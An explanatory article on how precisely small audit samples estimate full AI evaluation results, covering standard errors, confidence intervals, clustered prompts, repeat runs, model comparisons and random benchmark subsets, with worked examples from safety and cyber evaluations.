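# How reliable rapid audit samples are as estimates of full AI evaluation results

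## What does a rapid audit sample estimate?

Developers, outside auditors and government institutes test an AI model by giving it a set of questions, scenarios or tasks and grading its responses. A full evaluation is the complete planned run of such a test, including every item, every repeat and the final grading. A rapid audit sample is a smaller or earlier set of tests that an auditor uses to estimate the full result before the full evaluation is complete. Such sampling is only a small part of what people usually mean by an AI audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, including company practices, with access to non-public information.

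Suppose an auditor has a set of 2,000 safety prompts, each asking a model for something it should withhold. The auditor picks 100 of them at random and runs each one once. The grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure) marks 12 responses as failures, so the sample's failure rate is 12%.

### Why auditors run 100 prompts and not 2,000

A set of short prompts may cost little to run, but tests of AI agents, which work through many steps on each task, can be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026), a study of ways to shorten agent tests, draws on a public record of measured costs for five software benchmarks. In that record, one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, and a team developing a model may want dozens of passes.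 *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a higher figure for SWE-bench Verified, thousands of dollars on some models, and argues that costs on this scale shut out independent and academic testers. The two figures for SWE-bench Verified need not conflict, since the price varies widely between models.

The cost of a sample is roughly proportional to its size. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reports 10,000 random draws at each of four sizes, from 5% to 30% of the 500 tasks, for six recorded runs. On average, a 10% subset used 10% of the tokens, the units of text that developers bill for. At that rate, the auditor's 100 prompts cost about 5% of the full run, though the cost can vary between draws because some items take far longer. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which covers agents that probe software for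 security holes, recommends using such subsets for frequent checks and running the full evaluation periodically.

Evaluators are often shorter of time than of money, especially before a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited time and access can make evaluations less rigorous and lower the confidence they deserve.

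### One number, three targets

The auditor's 12% could serve as an estimate of three different quantities.

The full-set failure rate is the share of the 2,000 prompts on which the model would fail. This rate is fixed, and the auditor could find it by running the other 1,900 prompts. The estimate from the sample is about 240 failures in the full set.

The general failure rate is the rate over all prompts of that kind, including the many that nobody has written down. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction for accuracy scores between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance over the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider margin of uncertainty because the questions in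 the set are only a selection from that universe. NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also aims to estimate the general rate, and treats the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". That assumption is less realistic for safety prompts, because people write them and often keep the ones that work.

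The failure rate in use is the share of unsafe responses once the model is in a product, with that product's users, instructions and filters. This is usually what the public wants to know, and the sample's 12% may be far from it. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 prompts are attacks, worded to get round the model's refusals, and the model fails on 52% of them. The other 1,600 are plain requests, and it fails on 2%. That makes 208 + 32 = 240 failures, or 12% of the full set, so the sample's estimate of the full-set rate is exactly right. Among real users, attacks might make up only one request in 200. The rate in use would then be 0.5% × 52% + 99.5% × 2% = 2.25%, less than a fifth of the sample's estimate. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if real users get unsafe responses by persisting over long conversations and the test set has only single prompts.

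Developers build such gaps into their tests on purpose. OpenAI built one of the sets used in GPT-5.5's safety tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A hard set is useful for tracking progress because a model that already passes nearly every case has little room to improve its score.

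Anthropic and OpenAI ran into the same limit in the summer of 2025, when each company ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which an automated auditor held long simulated conversations with each model. The scores for cooperation with misuse were averaged over about 1,250 conversations, but running more from the same seeds would not have fixed two problems. First, the results depended heavily on "a fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts", so the researchers conclude that the absolute values are not meaningful, though clear differences between models generally are. Second, they tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces with some filters relaxed, and they caution that many findings will not carry over to ChatGPT.

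An audit can try to estimate directly how often a problem occurs in real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI takes real past conversations, has the unreleased model rewrite the next response, and counts how often the problem appears. After release, it repeats the count on live traffic and compares the results. This method requires real conversations, which outside auditors rarely have.

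### Chance error and bias

Sampling error is the gap caused by which items happened to be drawn. Another random 100 items might have contained 9 failures, or 15. This error shrinks as the sample grows and, according to *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed surveys, disappears when the sample includes the whole list. Non-sampling error comes from problems that a larger sample doesn't fix, such as missing kinds of prompt, a grader who misjudges responses, or test conditions unlike real ones. The same paper describes a magazine's election poll that sampled 10 million people but got the result wrong because the list it drew from did not match the voters.

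A short identity joins the two. Let *m* be the average estimate over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. The error of any one estimate splits into two parts:

estimate − target = (estimate − *m*) + (*m* − target)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all possible samples gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because the estimates lie on average at *m*. What remains is

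mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance is the spread of the estimates around their average, and bias is the distance from that average to the target. Under simple random sampling, only the variance depends on the number of items sampled. In the invented case, the bias is zero for the full-set rate and 12 − 2.25 = 9.75 points for the rate in use. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points. It assumes one fixed response per prompt. The middle column also assumes that the 2,000 prompts are a random draw from all prompts of that kind.

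| Prompts run | Full-set rate | General rate | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.8 |

Evaluating the full set instead of the sample takes twenty times the work. It eliminates the error in estimating the full-set result, but reduces the error in estimating the rate in real use by only about half a point. An auditor who wants to know the rate in real use would do better to spend the money on finding out what users ask.

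The usual margin of error does not reveal this, since it describes the variance alone. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) makes the point about polls: conventional confidence intervals capture sampling error and leave out the rest of the total. One can check an interval by its coverage, which is how often intervals made in the same way contain the true value. If the auditor ran many such audits and gave a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 should contain the full-set rate. Fewer than one in ten of those same intervals would contain the 2.25% of real use. (Survey researchers also speak of "coverage error", which is something else: a mismatch between the list and the population. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in online behavioural data, notes that it exists before anyone draws a sample.)

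An auditor's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, if an auditor gives a 70% chance that the full run will stay under some limit, and does this for many evaluations, about 70% of the full runs should stay under their limits. An auditor can be well calibrated about full runs but badly calibrated about what happens after release.

### Five ways to make a test quick

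To save time, an auditor can run fewer items, repeat each item fewer times, drop whole categories, give human testers less time, or test an earlier version of the model. Only running fewer items or fewer repeats can produce a random sample of the full evaluation.

How well a smaller sample represents the full set depends largely on how the auditor picks the items. A random draw gives each of the 2,000 prompts the same chance of being selected. If the file lists the plain requests first, taking the first 100 lines would over-represent them.

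The number of attempts per task matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and five attempts per task for every agent. Using one attempt per task makes the average score noisier but doesn't bias it, because each attempt is a random draw from the model's possible responses. Miller separates the variance from the choice of questions from the variance among responses to the same question. In his example, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and going from five attempts to one slightly more than doubles the total variance.

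Using fewer repeats is a bigger problem when counting the prompts that ever fail, because the count misses more of the prompts that fail rarely. A prompt that fails one time in 20 will pass three attempts in a row 86% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three attempts per prompt and recorded no failures on a large majority of prompts for several models, although earlier runs on a calibration model had shown intermittent failures.

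Dropping categories biases the estimate because the omitted prompts have no chance of selection. An auditor who skipped the 400 attacks and drew 100 prompts from the other 1,600 would expect 2 failures instead of 12.

When human testers look for failures by hand, their sample is whatever they think to try, rather than a selection from a list. A shorter session probably misses the failures that take the most ingenuity to find. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 before its release, three of its experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model and found that some harmless-sounding framings weakened its refusals. They did not test systematically for jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards), so they remained uncertain whether a determined user could get past those safeguards.

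Of the ways to reduce an evaluation, testing an earlier model version is the hardest to detect from the results, because the auditor may still have run every item. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio says it had access to several checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) and gives results for one it was told was representative of the launch version. OpenAI's biological content filters were off during that work. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after the limited release, when the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to testing versions as close to deployment as it can get, and to disclosing how long it had access and how too little time may have affected its judgment. Even when an auditor tests the right version, changes to the system can make an accurate conclusion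 misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues.

SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. On a virology test of 322 questions, with at least ten runs of each, the model scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin probably reflects only the variation between runs on this fixed set. If the questions were treated as a sample of all similar virology questions, Miller's formula would give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1.8 points, assuming evenly spread difficulty. SecureBio also ran 542 prompts that check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but only the GPT-5.4 result included OpenAI's filters. SecureBio therefore drew "no clear conclusion" about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment.

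## How far off can a small random sample be by chance?

When about 12% of responses are failures, a random sample of 100 prompts typically misses the true rate by about 3 percentage points. About one such sample in 20 misses by more than 6 points. These figures come from the standard error.

### The standard error

Score each response 1 if the grader marks it as a failure and 0 if not. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single score has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add, so the total of *n* scores has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², and the standard error is the square root of the result:

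standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The auditor doesn't know *p*, so she uses the observed 12% instead. That gives √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.0325, or 3.25 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

The formula assumes independent draws, but the auditor never draws the same prompt twice. If the first few prompts include more than their share of failures, fewer failures remain for the later ones, so any two scores have a slight negative covariance. Its size follows from an extreme case. A sample of all *N* prompts has no sampling error, so in that case the covariances must exactly cancel the variances, which requires a covariance of −*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1) for each pair. In a smaller sample, the same covariance multiplies the variance by

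(*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)

This factor is the finite-population correction. For 100 prompts out of 2,000 it is 0.95, which lowers the standard error only from 3.25 points to 3.17. For 1,000 prompts out of 2,000 it would lower the standard error by 29%. When the sample is a small part of the set, the size of the set hardly affects accuracy. A sample of 100 prompts out of 200,000 would be almost as accurate as 100 out of 2,000.

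The correction applies only when the auditor is estimating the rate on the full set, because she has already seen part of that set. If she is estimating the rate over all similar prompts, a random 100 from a random 2,000 is equivalent to a random 100 from the larger population, almost none of which she has seen.

The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also matters after a full run. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* computes intervals for several models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. NIST finds that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it includes error from the choice of questions even though the model answered all of them.

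### Four kinds of interval

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve. For 12 failures in 100, the interval runs from 5.6% to 18.4%.

The textbook interval can exclude plausible true rates because it uses the standard error at the observed rate for every possible true rate. If the true rate were 19%, for example, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and a result of 12% would be only 1.8 standard errors too low. That result would not be unusual, but the interval excludes 19%.

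The Wilson interval fixes this by checking each possible rate against its own standard error. It keeps every *p* for which the observed rate *r* lies within 1.96 standard errors, calculated at *p*. Solving for the two ends, with *z* = 1.96, gives

[ *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the auditor's sample, this is 13.4% ± 6.4 points, or 7.0% to 19.8%. If she wants to estimate the failure rate on the full set of 2,000 prompts, she can apply the finite-population correction by treating her 100 prompts as 105. The interval becomes 7.1% to 19.6%, or about 140 to 390 failures.

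The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, *f* failures in *n* prompts give a Beta(1 + *f*, 1 + *n* − *f*) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

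| Method | 3 failures in 25 | 12 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | −0.7% to 24.7% | 5.6% to 18.4% |
| Wilson | 4.2% to 30.0% | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Exact | 2.5% to 31.2% | 6.4% to 20.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.4% to 30.2% | 7.0% to 19.8% |

With 25 prompts, the textbook interval can include negative failure rates, and with no failures it shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions. They also simulated how often different intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often for smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals,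 which resample the observed results many times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates that were mostly high or mostly low, and found that the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the textbook ones.

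Miller recommends the textbook formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works there. They don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because the Wilson interval takes no extra effort and does no worse on large samples. For a rapid audit of 100 prompts, the two intervals differ by about 1.5 percentage points at each end, which could matter if the maximum acceptable failure rate is between 18% and 20%.

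### Prompts that come in groups

Many test sets contain groups of related prompts. For each scenario, a safety set might have five prompts that, for example, ask for the same dangerous instructions in different ways. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so the second prompt adds less information than the first.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the results within a group are. At 0, two prompts from the same scenario are no more alike than two from different scenarios. At 1, all five always give the same result. With *m* prompts per scenario, the total score for a scenario has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each covariance being ICC times the variance. The variance of the estimated rate is therefore larger than under independence by the factor

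design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Suppose the auditor's 100 prompts came from 20 scenarios with 5 prompts each, and the ICC was 0.5. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size would be 100/3, or about 33. This is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. The standard error would rise from 3.25 points to 5.6, and the Wilson interval would widen to about 5% to 27%. Adding more prompts to the same 20 scenarios would help little, because the effective sample size could never exceed 20/0.5 = 40.

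This problem arises when the auditor selects whole scenarios. If she draws single prompts at random from the full set, the ordinary standard error for the full-set rate is correct, however related the prompts are. But the full set itself has this problem when it is used to estimate the rate over all similar prompts. If its 2,000 prompts came from 400 scenarios of 5, they would estimate that rate only about as precisely as 667 independent prompts.

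Miller measured the effect on existing tests with Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34, about three times as large, when he allowed for the shared passages. Allowing for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large for MGSM, which has the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, and 1.1 times as large for RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage.

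Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether the design effect predicts how much real scores vary. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from a small model's results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems that researchers made by filling in templates in many different ways. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template samples contained the target only 51% of the time.

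The ICC in a separate set of pilot questions was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by the square root of 7.7, about 2.8, gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. With this design effect, the 100 problems gave about as precise an estimate as 13 independent ones would have.

Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. The ICC there was only 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave an estimate only as precise as one from about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

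The finite-population correction also matters more here than in the auditor's case, because a sample may use a large share of the available groups. Qiu predicted how much the standard deviation would grow when the same number of problems came from fewer groups. Without the correction, these predictions were off by 13% to 35%.

An auditor cannot reliably estimate the design effect from a sample of only a few scenarios. When Qiu resampled whole groups, a common method, the 95% intervals covered the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary intervals using an ICC from earlier data raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, public results from three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. But the ICC depends on the model as well as the test, so an auditor should not assume that 0.74 or 0.037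 holds for her safety prompts.

### More prompts or more repeats?

Chance error comes partly from differences between prompts and partly from randomness in the responses to each one. If the auditor runs each of *n* prompts *K* times, Miller's formula for the variance of the estimated rate is

( variance between prompts + variance within prompts / *K* ) / *n*

With one run per prompt, the between-prompt and within-prompt variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the ordinary standard error already includes both. Running each prompt more times reduces only the error from within-prompt variance, while adding prompts reduces the error from both.

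In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, the variance within questions is twice the variance between them. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third, four runs by half, and six by five-ninths. Even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two-thirds.

These gains are smaller than they look because the repeats use up runs that could have gone to new questions. In Miller's example, 100 runs give a variance of 0.0025 when spent on 100 questions run once and 0.0033 when spent on 50 questions run twice. If new questions are available and cost no more than repeats, an auditor estimating an average rate should run each question once.

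Repeats become worthwhile when a new item costs much more than another attempt at an old one. An agent task may need its own software environment, for example, and a safety scenario may need an expert to write it. If preparing an item costs *c* times as much as one attempt, the best number of attempts is

√( *c* × variance within items / variance between items )

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the second ratio as 0.28 on a programming test. Repeats therefore became worthwhile once an item cost about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. At that ratio, even unlimited repeats would cut the variance by only about 22%, a third of the largest possible cut in Miller's example. The study still recommends at least two attempts per item, because an evaluator cannot separate the two variances with only one.

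The average score does not show how much of the variation is between questions and how much is between attempts at the same question. In an example from NIST, the tested models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Repeats would therefore help more on the logic questions. NIST separates the two kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each tested model. This method can also give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it needs more assumptions about the data.

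Repeating prompts is also useful when the auditor wants to measure performance on a fixed set of prompts and has already run all of them. The choice of prompts then adds no error, and the only randomness left is the variation between responses to the same prompt.

### Comparing two models

Audits often compare a new model with an older one. If the two models ran on separate random samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If both ran on the same prompts, the auditor can compare them prompt by prompt and get a more precise estimate of the difference.

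Suppose the older model fails on 12 of the 100 prompts and a new version fails on 20, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the auditor treats the results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18. Because the interval includes zero, the auditor could not rule out that the models are equally safe.

But suppose she looks at the individual prompts and finds that both models fail on the same 10, the older one alone on 2 and the new one alone on 10. The 88 prompts on which the models agree are no evidence of which is safer. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the 100 paired differences, is 3.4 points, and the interval is about 1 to 15 points. McNemar's test uses only the 12 prompts on which the models disagree. If neither model were worse, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed on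 each of those prompts, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time.

Pairing helps more when the same prompts are hard for both models. Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' question scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third, if there is no randomness within questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives examples in which pairing lets evaluators detect differences several times smaller. Pairing requires results for each prompt, which developers often do not publish.

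Even a paired comparison can miss a large difference if the sample is small. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is over 9 points in the auditor's case. If the new version were truly 5 points worse, she would probably find no significant difference. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions in his example, again assuming no randomness within questions. With such randomness and only 198 questions, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

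Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that model rankings on agent tests also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, and that adding tasks does not remove this dependence.

Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor compares two equally safe models in 20 separate categories, using a 5% significance level each time, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplying the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. It then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the previous one to match it.

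*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for such tests, applied the method to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant (adjusted *p* = 0.065 for each): GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8).

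Before the correction, each of these gaps has a *p*-value of about 0.02 to 0.03, so someone who had planned only that one comparison would have called it significant. Chandrahas had only total scores, so he had to treat the models' answers as unpaired. He argues that three is an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps, since a paired test would probably be more sensitive. That holds only if the questions are otherwise independent, because related questions could increase the standard errors. Still, if a test with 14,042 questions cannot clearly separate models less than a point apart, a sample of 100 cannot either.

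### Three runs in ten against six in ten

Tests of long agent tasks often have far fewer than 100 runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks. One of these simulated cyberattacks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

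The success rate doubled between the two checkpoints, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but the Wilson intervals are wide, at about 11% to 60% for the first and 31% to 83% for the second. Overlapping intervals alone do not show that a difference could be due to chance, so testing the difference directly is better.

For small samples, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally capable, the successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among those attempts, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). These results alone are therefore weak evidence of improvement. The same calculation applies to the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5.

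A *p*-value of 0.37 does not mean a 37% chance that the checkpoints are equally capable. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is overly cautious in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is about 90%. It is therefore reasonable to expect an improvement, but its size is very uncertain. To detect a difference between true rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power, AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint, each using up to 100 million tokens.

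AISI had other evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had not completed it. The number of steps completed also helps, because an attempt that stops at step 30 counts as a failure just as one that stops at step 3 does. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI's charts of these averages shade the area between the worst and best attempts. Readers could mistake this band for a confidence interval, but it tends to widen with more attempts, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

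Small changes in such counts mean little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's earlier figure for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" as 2 of 10 rather than 3. The Wilson interval for 2 in 10 is about 6% to 51%, similar to the interval for 3 in 10.

All of these intervals describe success on one simulated network. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" repeat a single item, and even 1,000 attempts would not show how often the model would succeed against a different network.

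## How close have random subsets come to full benchmark scores?

A random tenth of a text benchmark gives a score about 3 percentage points from the full one, on average. For benchmarks of AI agents, the average gap is about 5.5 points. Both figures come from *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 70 benchmarks.

The study covers 44 text benchmarks, 16 multimodal ones (which include images) and 10 agent benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers had recorded scores for 5 to 20 models on every item. They drew 10,000 random subsets at each of six sizes and compared every model's average score on each subset with its average on the whole benchmark. The mean absolute error is the average distance between these two averages.

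| Share of items | Items in the median text benchmark | Items in the median agent benchmark | Error, text | Error, multimodal | Error, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 | 14 | 7.37 | 6.89 | 13.32 |
| 5% | 58 | 34 | 4.60 | 4.30 | 8.22 |
| 10% | 116 | 68 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| 15% | 173 | 102 | 2.51 | 2.34 | 4.38 |
| 20% | 231 | 136 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 3.65 |
| 50% | 578 | 340 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.82 |

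If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% margin of error is about two and a half times the mean absolute error, which is 0.8 standard errors. On a benchmark where random 10% subsets miss the full score by 3.17 points on average, one subset in 20 would miss it by more than 7.8 points.

### Why agent benchmarks do worse

The errors shrink with subset size almost exactly as the standard-error formula predicts. With the finite-population correction, the error from a share *f* of the items is proportional to √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 1 for half the items, 3 for a tenth and 7 for a fiftieth. Scaling up the text error at 50% therefore predicts errors of 3.15 points for a tenth of the items and 7.35 for a fiftieth, and the measured errors are 3.17 and 7.37. For agents, the predicted errors are 5.46 and 12.7, and the measured errors are 5.48 and 13.32. The agent prediction is less accurate at the smallest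 size, probably because some of those subsets contain only one or two tasks.

A 5% sample is about 700 questions on MMLU but four or five tasks on Terminal-Bench. Four of the ten agent benchmarks have fewer than 300 tasks: Terminal-Bench (89), Toolathlon (108), tau-bench (165) and MultiChallenge (273). Differences in size alone would make the average error on agent benchmarks about 1.5 times the average on text benchmarks, but the measured ratio is 1.7 to 1.8. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scores themselves, since pass-or-fail results vary most when a model passes about half the items.

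The error depends on the type of score too. Ling and colleagues also tested Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated drives. Estimates from random halves of the set were off by an average of 2.34 points for the success rate but only 1.14 for the driving score, which gives partial credit. Graded scores vary less from item to item than pass/fail scores. A safety audit could likewise reduce its error by grading how harmful each response is, provided the grades still separate safe models from unsafe ones.

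Each of these errors is the difference between a subset's score and the full score from the same recorded run. If an auditor tested 100 prompts and someone else later ran all 2,000 afresh, randomness in the responses would make the gap between their scores somewhat larger than the errors in the table.

### When every model looks better than it is

Suppose the auditor from the earlier examples runs 20 models on the same 100 prompts, and each model would fail on 12% of the full set of 2,000. Each estimated failure rate has a standard error of 3.17 percentage points. If the 100 prompts happen to be easier than the rest, most of the 20 models will look safer than they are.

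Ling and colleagues describe this with a short piece of theory. The error of model *m* is its score on the subset minus its score on the full set:

*E*ₘ = subset score − full score

The common shift is the average of these errors over all the models. It measures how much easier or harder the subset is than the whole benchmark, if an item's difficulty is the average score of the models on it. Suppose that all *M* models have the same standard error and that the scores of any two of them have correlation *ρ* across items. Counting variances and covariances, as for prompts that come in groups, gives

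standard deviation of common shift = standard error × √( *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M* )

Testing more models shrinks only the second term under the root. With *ρ* = 0.5, the standard deviation of the common shift is 2.30 points for 20 models and approaches 2.24 as more models are added. If the models' scores were uncorrelated, it would be 0.71 points for 20 models. Ling and colleagues found that correlations are generally positive, which they attribute to similar architectures, overlapping training data and the training of some models on others' output. Such models tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

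In any draw, the average size of the models' errors is at least the size of the common shift, because the common shift is the average of those errors. With 20 models and *ρ* = 0.5, the common shift exceeds 4.5 points in about one draw in 20, so the models' scores are off by more than 4.5 points on average at least that often. Most draws have much smaller errors, and the theory puts the most common result in this example near 1.8 points, the error that would remain if the common shift were zero. Ling and colleagues call this distribution "long-tailed", meaning that most subsets give small errors and a few give large ones.

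In this theory, which assumes that each model's error follows a bell curve, random samples go wrong no more often than textbook statistics predict. The average error is about 2.5 points in the example for any value of *ρ*. Correlation makes the errors bunch together, so a single draw can be good for nearly all models or bad for nearly all of them. An auditor who tests only one model faces just the ordinary standard error.

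Different models' errors on the same random subset tend to be large or small together, more so on some benchmarks than others. If the errors of 20 models were independent, the standard deviation of their average error across subsets would be about 17% of its mean. With random fifths of the questions, it was 22% for GPQA, a set of hard science questions (0.68 points on a mean of 3.12), and 43% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions (1.01 on 2.35).

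Evaluators often choose one subset and reuse it for many models, and *HoloCosm* (2026) notes that this makes the quality of that particular subset important. Ten random subsets at each of several sizes, on three benchmarks, varied substantially in how well they preserved the full results. An auditor who keeps using an easy subset will therefore repeatedly underestimate failure rates, and comparing the audits with each other will not reveal the error.

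If the auditor drew a new subset for each model, these errors would average out over many audits, but she could no longer compare models on the same prompts, where the shift they share cancels. That shift matters most when she compares a failure rate with a fixed limit.

### Keeping the best of 128 random subsets

Ling and colleagues propose a method, BestRand, that reduces the common shift by rejecting unrepresentative draws. It uses a few other models, called probe models, to judge how representative a subset is. Suppose the auditor wants to run 200 of her 2,000 prompts. With the study's default settings, she would:

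1. draw a random pool of 800 prompts, four times as many as she needs;
2. run five probe models on the whole pool and record each one's average score;
3. draw 128 random subsets of 200 prompts from the pool and calculate the probes' averages on each, using the scores already recorded;
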